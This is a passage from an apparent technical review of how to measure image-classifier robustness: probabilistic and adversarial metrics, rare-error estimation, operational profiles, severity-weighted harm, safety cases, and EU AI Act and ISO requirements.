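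Wang and colleagues give a medical version of the example. One network is adversarially robust on 80% of scans but often fails on the rest when the scanner adds noise, while another is right on 95% of noisy scans overall. They prefer the second network, which makes fewer mistakes only if the first fails on more than a quarter of the noisy scans in the remaining 20%. Robust accuracy alone doesn't show which network is better because it is only a lower limit on probabilistic robustness, and only if the noise stays inside the ball.

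### Estimating rare errors

The simplest way to estimate PR(x) is to draw random perturbations, run the classifier on each and count the errors. For B, 10,000 draws around an image would produce about 100 errors, so the estimate of the 1% rate would typically be off by about a tenth of its value. Estimating an error rate of p with the same relative precision takes about 100/p draws, or 100 billion draws for a rate of one in a billion. With far fewer draws, the tester will probably see no errors and can't distinguish the rate from zero.

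Webb and colleagues solved this with multilevel splitting, a method that goes back to a 1951 paper on particle transmission. It breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. To measure how close the classifier is to an error, they used a number s, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the original class. An error occurs when s reaches zero. The steps are as follows, with the settings from their first experiment.

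1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from the distribution and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Try 1,000 small random moves on each copy, rejecting any that would take s below the level. This spreads the copies out.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level each time. When the level reaches zero, multiply together the shares that survived each round.

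If each of 11 rounds keeps 10% of the samples and 30% of the final set are errors, the estimated probability of error is 0.1¹¹ × 0.3, or three in a trillion. This takes about 110 million runs of the network, compared with about 33 trillion for plain sampling at similar precision.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already formally proved that, of 500 properties of this network, 172 could fail and 328 could not. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed 8 of the rarest failures. Splitting found a failure for all 172 properties, typically in about three seconds. Both methods estimated zero for the other 328.

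This partly answers the argument of Carlini and colleagues that a million random trials would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a billion. Splitting can find such a fault and, unlike an adversarial search, estimate how often it occurs. But it can't prove that there are no errors. If none exist, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen limit. The method could also miss an isolated pocket of errors if s doesn't rise in the region around it.

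Splitting is slow for large networks. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, one estimate for an image took 5 to 15 minutes with a network of about two million parameters. At ten minutes each, 10,000 test images would take 69 days on the same hardware.

The average over a dataset is much easier to estimate. Wang and colleagues found that one random perturbation per image is usually enough, because a fragile minority of images causes most of the misclassifications and the sampling errors cancel across thousands of images. The test then takes no longer than measuring clean accuracy. But it can't support a claim of extreme reliability, since 10,000 trials without a misclassification show only that the error rate is probably below 0.03%.

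For a single image, a tester may only need to show that the error rate is below some limit. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, recommend the exact binomial test for this, because the usual approximation can mislead when samples are few or errors are rare. At the 5% significance level, 299 random perturbations without an error show that the rate is below 1%. If one perturbation causes an error, the tester needs 473 in total to show the same. Mu and Lim also use the share of images that pass to set limits on overall probabilistic robustness, but these limits can be wide. If 90% of images pass this test, their formulas place overall robustness between about 80% and 99.9%. Trying one perturbation on each of 10,000 images would give a far narrower range.

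### Replacing the maximum with an average

Wang and colleagues call their measure for a whole classifier the statistically robust risk:

statistically robust risk = E [ average over δ from D(x) of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

This risk is the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues, with the maximum over the ball replaced by an average over the distribution of perturbations. If the loss L is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is one minus the overall probabilistic robustness.

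To see how much the two risks differ, Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 in four ways and tested each on clean images, on images with random noise and under attack. They drew the noise uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball with a radius of about 8/255 or 25/255. The attack had a radius of about 8/255.

| Training | Clean images | Noise, 8/255 | Noise, 25/255 | Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
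| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Noise, 8/255 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Noise, 25/255 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

The network trained on mild noise correctly classified 92.4% of mildly noisy images but almost none of the images altered by an attack of the same maximum size. This fits the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an attack that changes each of n inputs by ε moves the output by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Uniform noise with the same limit on each input typically moves the output by only εm√(n/3), because most of the changes cancel. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the attack's effect is 96 times that of the noise.

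The adversarially trained network scored 88.1% both with and without mild noise. In mild noise, it trailed the noise-trained network by 4.3 points because it was less accurate to begin with, and even the ordinary network did slightly better. In strong noise, however, adversarial training beat ordinary training by 28.5 points. It is therefore a reasonable defence against noise, although it took about six times as long as either of the other methods.

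The two networks' errors were also distributed differently, much as in the example of A and B. Both networks were right on almost every noisy version of more than 80% of the test images. On the remaining images, the adversarially trained network was nearly always wrong, while the noise-trained network was often right on some versions and wrong on others.

Low statistical risk also carries over to new images better than low adversarial risk does. The network trained on noise at 8/255 fell from 98.1% accuracy on training images to 92.4% on test images under the same noise, while the adversarially trained network fell from 67.3% to 40.1% under attack. In Wang and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the upper limit on the gap between training and test statistical risk grows with the logarithm of the width of the network's widest layer, while a related term for adversarial risk grows at least with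 the square root of the number of inputs. This suggests that the adversarial gap will be larger but doesn't prove it, because a gap can be small even when its upper limit is large.

The loss L can also include harm, so errors and perturbations can be weighted together. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues made failing to recognise an 8 count 100 times as much as failing to recognise any other digit, as a stand-in for missing a pedestrian. With Gaussian noise, the ordinary network's weighted loss was several orders of magnitude higher than that of a network trained on noise. The noise-trained network had a lower loss on noisy digits than the ordinary network had on clean ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many heavily weighted mistakes the training prevented, because the loss also penalises correct answers given with low confidence.

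### Where the distribution comes from

A claim about probabilistic robustness is only as reliable as the distribution of perturbations it assumes. Suppose a road-sign classifier errs on 0.1% of pictures with light sensor noise and 20% of those with heavy noise. If 1% of pictures have heavy noise, the overall error rate is 0.3%. If 5% do, it is 1.1%. The same classifier would therefore meet a 0.5% limit in the first case and fail it in the second.

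Most researchers have not based the distribution of perturbations on measurements. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 studies that estimate statistical measures of robustness. Twelve use random noise limited by an ℓp norm, two use changes such as rotation, and one alters characters in text.

Uniform noise in a norm ball is no more natural than the ball itself, and in one respect it is a worse model. Suppose a lamp brightens every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 5/255. This common kind of change lies within the usual ball, so a worst-case test covers it. Under uniform noise, however, each value moves up or down independently, and the chance that all 3,072 move in the same direction is about one in 10⁹²⁴. A test with uniform noise therefore gives practically no weight to this change. Fog and blur also change neighbouring pixels together, so independent noise leaves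 them out too.

Wang and colleagues reply that the distribution need not match reality exactly, provided it covers every perturbation of concern. On MNIST, a network trained with noise from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional very large changes, did fairly well on images with uniform noise. But both kinds of noise alter each pixel independently, and training on noise can make a network worse at handling other kinds of change, as Ford and colleagues found with fog.

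In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) instead model the perturbations separately for each application and input. For example, a temperature sensor may be less precise on hot days, and a percentage can't exceed 100. They estimate how likely these perturbations are to change a given prediction. An insurer could use this to show a rejected customer that slightly different data would not have changed the decision, or to send the less certain cases to a person.

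They also explain why the distance to the nearest adversarial example is a poor substitute for the probability that a random perturbation changes the answer. One input may lie very close to a small region of another class, while a second lies farther from the boundary but is near it on several sides. Random perturbations may be equally likely to change the answer for both inputs, even though an adversarial test would rate the first as much less robust. On two small standard datasets, ranking the predictions by adversarial distance gave a partly different order from ranking them by probability.

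Scher and Trügler's main example is a neural network that predicts poor visibility at Graz airport in Austria from ten weather variables. The variables come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that supplies a best estimate for each hour and ten alternative versions. They used the spread of the ten versions to estimate each variable's uncertainty in each hour and how the uncertainties were related. Given this uncertainty, the prediction had almost no chance of changing for many hours. It was never more likely to change than to stay the same, which the adversarial distances could not have shown.

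Unlike uniform noise, this distribution is based on evidence about the data, but that evidence is limited. Ten versions can vary in at most nine independent directions, so with ten variables the estimate assigns no uncertainty to at least one combination of them. The estimate also omits failures such as a broken data feed. The method checks only whether a prediction changes, so a very stable forecast can still be wrong.

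Scher and Trügler say their approach suits only inputs with few dimensions, because sampling a large space takes too many draws. That is true for finding rare errors, but the precision of a simple error count doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Describing the distribution is a bigger obstacle. For a CIFAR-10 image, specifying how the uncertainties of all 3,072 values are related takes about 4.7 million numbers. Measuring a few physical quantities is easier. An engineer could record how far a camera tilts on its mount over a month, then test the classifier on rotations drawn from that record.

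### The lowest probability over a set of distributions

Where nobody knows the distribution, a tester can look for the least favourable one in some set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define their measure as

NPPR(x) = the lowest value of PR(x) over all distributions D in the set

This value can't be higher than the probabilistic robustness for any one distribution in the set, and it can't be lower than the worst-case result as long as every distribution stays inside the ball. If the set contains every distribution on the ball, it includes one that puts all its weight on the worst perturbation, and the measure equals robust accuracy. The choice of set therefore determines where the result falls between the average and the worst case.

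The researchers estimate the measure by training a second, small network. This network generates random perturbations from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and adjusts the mixture to cause as many errors as possible. The table shows results for three ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255. Each result is a share of the images that the network classified correctly without noise.

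| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Least favourable mixture found | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | 94.9% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 0.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.4% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 0.0% |

ResNet18 did best in uniform noise, but ResNet50 did best by ten points against the least favourable mixture. Someone choosing between them by their results in uniform noise could choose the wrong one. AutoAttack broke all three models completely, so its results could not distinguish them.

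The estimates are less cautious than the definition suggests, because the search may not find the worst distribution. In another test of ResNet18, the search gave 76.3% when the mixture could depend on both the image and its label, but 64.9% when it could depend only on the label. The first set of distributions includes the second, so its true minimum can't be higher than 64.9%, and the search must have missed a more damaging distribution. The reported figures are therefore upper limits on the true minimum, much as attacks give upper limits on robust accuracy.

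The measure also doesn't ensure that the perturbations are realistic. The second network uses images and labels, but no recordings of real noise, to learn which perturbations harm the classifier. A score of 76% means that the ball contains a harmful distribution, but a camera might never produce anything like it. The score would be more informative about safety if engineers limited the set to distributions that their sensor could produce. That would again require measurements, though less exact ones.

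### Errors that are rare by chance and easy to find

The main objection to all these measures is that an attacker searches for perturbations that cause errors, however rare, rather than choosing perturbations at random. A classifier can therefore score almost 100% on probabilistic robustness and fail nearly every time someone attacks it.

In his dissent from Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow described errors that have zero volume but are easy to find. Any smooth distribution of noise gives these errors no weight. He thought that their volume mattered less for security than whether they work against many models and whether an attacker can repeat them. Webb and colleagues accept this limit on their method and recommend using it where perturbations arise by chance.

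Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured how often random noise triggers these errors. They trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart, then attacked each image with a small perturbation chosen to change the answer. For each image where the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the attack. The table gives the median results on test images. The last three columns show the share of successfully attacked images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations caused an error.

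| Images | Accuracy | Vulnerable to attack | Noise up to 2 times | Noise up to 5 times | Noise up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |

A tester using random noise five times as large as the attack would have found no error for about 95% of the vulnerable traffic signs. In CIFAR-10 experiments, training with even large random perturbations left the networks about as vulnerable to attack as before and considerably less accurate.

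Sutton and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem. If an input lies at distance ε from a flat boundary between classes, and a tester draws perturbations uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius δ, then

probability of an error ≤ ½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of inputs. Almost all directions in a space with thousands of dimensions run nearly parallel to the boundary, so a random step hardly ever crosses it. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise up to five times the distance to the boundary, the limit is about 3 in 10²⁸. At ten times the distance, it is about one in 10 million, so 2,000 draws should reveal an error for at most 0.02% of images. The measured share was 41%. Real boundaries may curve towards the image, or the attack may have missed a closer error. Either way, the theorem overstates how well errors hide from large noise, but it explains why small noise seldom reveals them.

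The same result is reassuring to someone concerned only with random noise, since an error with a probability of 3 in 10²⁸ will never occur by chance. Probabilistic robustness also measures how well a classifier resists a crude attacker who submits random variations until one works. Such an attacker would have a 95% chance of fooling classifier B within about 300 tries, but almost no chance against a classifier with an error rate of one in a trillion. The measure is a poor guide to how a classifier would perform against an attacker who can compute gradients or learn from its answers.

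An operator who faces both noise and attackers can measure accuracy under each and weight the two results by how often each occurs, as Goodfellow suggested for clean and attacked inputs. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the network trained on mild noise was 4.3 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one in that noise, but 39.9 points less accurate under attack. If all errors do equal harm, the adversarially trained network is better only when attacks make up more than 9.7% of inputs. If errors under attack do 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.11%. The attack took only seven steps, and a stronger one would probably raise both thresholds.

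## Reliability and safety cases: combining likelihood and severity

Probabilistic robustness weights the perturbations around each image by likelihood, but it counts every test image equally. A traffic light in sunshine counts as much as one in freezing fog, although a car may encounter the sunny one a thousand times as often. Estimating how often a classifier will fail in use therefore also requires its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system will receive. Software engineers were already using such profiles in the early 1990s. Estimating harm also requires weighting each failure by its severity.

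### A sum over small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combined robustness tests with an operational profile. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each cell i. Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in the cell, and λ_i is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from it. The overall probability of misclassification per input is

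λ = Σ over cells i of Op_i × λ_i

Suppose three cells receive 70%, 29% and 1% of the inputs, and the classifier's error rates in those cells are 0.1%, 1% and 50%. The overall error rate is 0.86%, and more than half of it comes from the cell that receives 1% of the inputs. The unweighted average of the three error rates would be 17%.

λ_i counts wrong labels, not changes of label, so each cell needs a single true label. Zhao and colleagues keep the cells smaller than the distance over which they expect labels to stay the same, relying on the separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured.

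Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and belongs to one of two classes. From the distances between points of different classes, they estimated that labels stay the same over distances of about 0.004013. They divided the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250), each with sides of 0.004. The calculation has four steps.

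1. To estimate Op_i, place a smooth bump over each data point and add the bumps together. Multiply their total height at the cell's centre by the cell's area.
2. Give the cell a true label. If it contains data points, use their label. If it is empty, let the classifier label random points in it and use the majority answer.
3. To estimate λ_i, draw random points in the cell and count the errors. If a cell contains data points of both classes, set λ_i to 1.
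4. Add up the products, and combine the uncertainties in all the estimates into one standard deviation. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is the estimate of λ plus 1.96 standard deviations.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on two artificial datasets, one with sparse data and one with dense data.

| Dataset | Test error | Average over cells | Cells weighted by use | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
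| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the Siemens data, most errors occur near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. Weighting by use therefore raises the estimate by nearly two thirds. In the sparse dataset, inputs are spread almost evenly, so the weights make little difference.

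The upper bounds are less reliable than they look. The method assumes that the data are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive. If so, the test error estimates the same probability as λ, yet it is nearly four times the upper bound for the Siemens data and almost ten times the bound for the sparse data. Zhao and colleagues interpret the low cell averages as a sign that the classifiers are robust. Another possible cause is the second step, which uses the classifier's own predictions to choose the true label for an empty cell. If the classifier errs on 90% of the cell, its wrong answer becomes the true label and the method records an error rate of 10%. Zhao and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, and they accept that this is a strong assumption if it performs very badly in some regions.

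They also assume that the estimates for different cells are independent, which makes the bound tighter. Neighbouring cells share data because each bump is about 50 cells wide, so their errors will tend to go in the same direction. For the Siemens data, the standard deviation is about 0.000004. (The paper calls this a variance, but the bound fits the formula only if it is a standard deviation.) If the errors in all 62,500 cells were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation could be up to 250 times as large, and the upper bound would be about 0.69%.

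### From a square to photographs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Dividing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into just two ranges would produce more than 10⁹²⁴ cells, almost all of them containing no photograph. Zhao and colleagues therefore used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, to reduce CIFAR-10 images to 16 numbers and MNIST digits to 8. They divided these compressed spaces into cells, kept only the most used ones (23,000 for CIFAR-10 and 170,000 for MNIST), and measured error rates in norm balls around images from each.

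The estimated error rate was 23.4% for CIFAR-10, where the test error was 8.5%, and 3.7% for MNIST, where the test error was 2.4%. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 estimate amounts to about 43 hours of computation. Neither estimate has an upper bound, because Zhao and colleagues left out the uncertainty in the cells' error rates.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues restored the bound by sampling norm balls at random and weighting each by the estimated probability that an input in operation falls inside it. Their bound covers only the uncertainty from this sampling. They assume that errors in the operational profile and in each ball's estimated error rate are negligible by comparison.

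The size of the balls matters more. For CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues used a radius of 0.1, or about 25/255, because the classes are far enough apart for labels to stay the same over that distance. They also assumed that every point in a ball is equally likely. Neither choice reflects what a camera does to a picture, and the radius can affect which classifier looks more reliable. In noise tests by Wang, Webb and Rainforth, adversarial training beat ordinary training only when the noise was strong. Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the estimated error rate on CIFAR-10, even though it raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3%. With smaller balls, it might have raised the estimated error rate too.

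They did find some evidence of the opposite in a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced the detector's average precision, a measure of how well it finds and names objects, from 98.8% to 80.1% on test images. According to the reliability estimate, a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness. The loss also varied between signs. Average precision fell from 99.0% to 52.0% for the one-way sign, but only from 98.9% to 98.5% for the "cross" sign.

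Dong and colleagues suggest using formal proofs to estimate each cell's error rate, λ_i. If a proof rules out errors in 90% of a cell, the assessor can cautiously set λ_i to 10%. This works in two dimensions but not for photographs. In a CIFAR-10 cell of radius 25/255, a certified ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 covers about one part in 10¹⁵²⁰ of the volume, so the cautious estimate would still be practically 100%.

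### Errors that the system is likely to meet

The operational profile can also guide the search for errors to fix. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines operational adversarial examples as those the system is relatively likely to meet in use. These inputs are natural, but some natural inputs don't qualify because the system will hardly ever meet them, such as a traffic light under the northern lights for a car in Madrid. The definition covers only errors that arise without an attacker, because a probability distribution describes attackers poorly.

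A 1984 study of conventional software found that about a third of the bugs would have taken 5,000 years of everyday use to appear. A tester who tries to find as many errors as possible may spend most of the budget on errors like these. For example, suppose pictures taken at dusk make up 10% of a classifier's inputs, and it errs on 1% of them. Upside-down pictures make up one input in a million, and it errs on 90% of those. Errors are far easier to find among the upside-down pictures, but fixing them all would prevent about one error per million inputs, while fixing the errors at dusk would prevent 1,000.

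The proposed testing method is a loop:

1. Estimate the operational profile and build a dataset that matches it.
2. Choose starting images that are both common in use and likely to be near errors.
3. Search around each image for an error, allowing only natural changes.
4. Retrain the classifier on the errors found.
5. Estimate its reliability again, and repeat until it is high enough.

Simply drawing inputs from the profile finds errors inefficiently, so the third step searches using the gradient of the loss, as attacks on the norm ball do. Methods developed for worst-case testing therefore remain useful, but with different starting points and permitted changes. The work proposes a plan but reports no experiments, so it does not show how much testing the loop would save.

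### Adding severity

A search guided by frequency alone would put a common nuisance ahead of a rarer error that kills someone. Severity adds a third factor to the sum:

expected harm per input = Σ over cells i of Op_i × [ Σ over answers k of λ_ik × H_ik ]

Here λ_ik is the probability that the classifier gives answer k to an input from cell i, and H_ik is the harm of that answer, which is zero if the answer is correct. H_ik can vary by cell as well as by answer, so it can take different values for missing a pedestrian 5 metres ahead and missing one at 500 metres, which a cost matrix does not allow.

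Zhao and colleagues note that if the points in their square stood for traffic lights, labelling red as green would be dangerous, while the other errors would only affect performance. They counted all errors equally to keep the example simple. The example below uses invented figures to show how much the distinction can matter.

A car drives in clear weather 95% of the time and in fog 5% of the time. Classifier A misclassifies 1% of pictures in clear weather and 20% in fog, while classifier B misclassifies 2% and 10%. In both kinds of weather, 10% of A's errors and 1% of B's are classifying a red light as green. Each of those errors counts as 100 units of harm, and any other error counts as one.

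| Per 100,000 pictures | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in clear weather | 950 | 1,900 |
| Errors in fog | 1,000 | 500 |
| All errors | 1,950 | 2,400 |
| Red called green | 195 | 24 |
| Expected harm | 21,255 | 4,776 |

A makes fewer errors, but B causes less than a quarter of the harm that A does. The choice hardly depends on the ratio being exactly 100, since B causes less harm whenever classifying red as green is more than about 3.6 times as bad as another error. An operator who also expects attacks can add them as another cell, with its own share of the inputs and the error rate measured under attack.

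Training can also weight errors by both likelihood and severity. Wang, Webb and Rainforth did this on MNIST, using stand-ins for both. To do the same for a traffic light classifier, a developer would need weather measurements and an estimate of how each error affects the car.

### Drift, rare catastrophes and intolerable cases

An operational profile can change after deployment. In the traffic light example, A makes fewer errors than B only while fog makes up less than about 9% of driving, so a foggy winter could reverse that ranking. B does less harm than A whatever the share of fog, but its expected harm rises by 17% if fog doubles from 5% to 10%.

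Some changes are harder to foresee. Willers and colleagues point out that manufacturers will release vehicles that look unlike any in the training data. They propose that cars send unfamiliar pictures back to the developers, who retrain the classifier and check the new version before installing it. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile from the inputs the classifier receives in use, which takes fairly little effort because nobody has to label them. Neither remedy prevents harm between the change and the update.

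Rare conditions are also hard to test. Of 1,000 pictures drawn at random from the example's profile, only about 50 would show fog. An error rate of 20% measured on 50 pictures has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Willers and colleagues recommend targeted tests of known difficult conditions, but warn that adding such pictures to a test set can distort the estimate of overall performance. Weighting each condition's error rate by its share of use corrects this distortion if the shares are known. Testing 500 pictures in each kind of weather reduces the standard error for fog to under 2 points, and weighting the two error rates by 95% and 5% still gives the correct overall rate.

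Weighting doesn't help with situations that nobody has thought of. Suppose a car meets a situation once in ten million pictures and always misreads it, and each misreading does a million times as much harm as an ordinary error. This would add 10,000 units to the expected harm per 100,000 pictures, more than twice B's total in the table. An ordinary test set would almost certainly contain no example of the situation.

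Zhao and colleagues suggest testing only the cells that account for, say, 99% of use and assuming that the classifier always errs in the rest. This works for error rates, because it adds less than one percentage point to the estimate, but it fails for harm. If every error in the untested 1% meant calling a red light green, the assumption would add 100,000 units of harm per 100,000 pictures, about 21 times B's total. Finding rare catastrophes therefore takes a deliberate search, by engineers who imagine what could go wrong or by algorithms that look for errors. Willers and colleagues warn that engineers may struggle to predict which situations are hard for a network, because it responds to patterns in the data rather than to what a scene means.

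Expected harm can also hide an unacceptable error rate in one condition. Suppose a manufacturer decides that the car may mistake a red light for green in at most 1 of every 500 pictures. Across all weather, A does so about once in 513 pictures, which meets the limit, but in fog it does so once in 50. B meets the limit in both conditions, with once in 5,000 in clear weather and once in 1,000 in fog. If the manufacturer applied the limit to each condition separately, it would reject A, even if A had lower expected harm than B.

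### The safety case

Engineers combine such limits in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. British regulations require one for nuclear installations. Dong and colleagues wrote a template for systems that contain machine learning. Its top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. "Acceptably safe" is vague, so the next claim replaces it with a list of safety requirements, and a separate argument must show that meeting them all is enough. Further claims divide the requirements among the system's parts until evidence, such as an estimate of λ, can support each one.

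They applied this to an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. To find the requirements, they used a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. In such a study, a team of experts asks what would happen if each flow of information deviated in one of a standard set of ways, such as arriving too late or having the wrong value. A wrong value sent from the object detector to the path planner could lead to erratic steering, a collision or a failed inspection. The suggested remedies included acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for recognising critical objects, and keeping the greatest safe distance when the detector is uncertain.

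A fault tree then links component failures to an accident and shows which failures must occur together. Suppose the robot hits a pipeline only if the detector misclassifies it and the acoustic guidance also fails. The guidance fails on 1 inspection in 100. If the operator tolerates one collision in 100,000 inspections, the detector may misclassify the pipeline on at most 1 inspection in 1,000, assuming the two failures are independent. If the guidance instead fails on 1 in 10 of the inspections where the detector fails, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000.

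Severity enters a safety case through the tolerable frequency of each accident, so frequent minor errors and rare fatal ones have separate limits. This removes the need for a single scale of harm, but someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use:

- British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
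- French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- In the United States, the maker of a new medical device must show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
- A principle called minimum endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the group in which that rate is lowest.

For the robot, they propose matching the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but note that a lack of data could make this difficult. They therefore show how to derive a limit for the detector but do not arrive at a justified number. Willers and colleagues find the same gap in road vehicles. They consider it an open question how far developers must reduce a safety concern, and want standards bodies to agree on thresholds.

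The template covers only object classification. A full safety case would also need evidence that the detector locates objects correctly, finds them in time and tracks them.

A safety case also needs a threat model. Willers and colleagues argue that changing pixel values inside a car's software is probably a negligible threat, because an attacker would have to break into every vehicle. A sticker on a road sign, by contrast, can affect every car that passes. Willers and colleagues still list adversarial training among the few defences that work to some degree, partly because developers can train on stickers or rotations instead of a norm ball.

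### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The International Electrotechnical Commission's definition is almost the same.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, but prescribes no norm, radius or minimum score. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a summary without legal force, describes resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies separately from protection against attacks, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks. A provider could therefore offer worst-case tests as evidence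 about attacks and tests weighted by use as evidence about everything else.

These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. An amending law signed in July 2026 postponed the dates, partly because technical standards were late. A system that conforms to the EU's official standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Developers therefore still had no official standard for what counts as appropriate robustness.

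*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its outputs is one practical difficulty. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) notes that experiments suggest such resilience is hard to achieve, and reviews theorems that help explain why.

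In the simplest example, the inputs are points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a point's class depends on which hemisphere it is in. With n = 3,072, at least 98% of the points lie within about 0.13 of the equator, so a small step can change their true class, and a perfect classifier correctly changes its answer too. A regulator who required constant answers within a fixed distance would be requiring errors in this case. The word "appropriate" allows a more sensible test.

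Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by certain older EU laws, including those on motor vehicles. Any similar duties for cars would have to come through vehicle legislation.

Carmakers also follow international standards such as ISO 26262, which covers functional safety. Willers and colleagues explain that it does not cover a detector that works as designed and still misses an object. ISO/PAS 21448, published in 2019, addresses such cases by requiring that the limitations of a system's intended function pose no unreasonable risk. In its terms, a network's poor performance in fog is a functional insufficiency, and a foggy morning is a triggering event that can lead to an error. In 2022, ISO replaced this document with a full standard, ISO 21448, and in 2024 it published ISO/PAS 8800 on the safety of AI in road vehicles.
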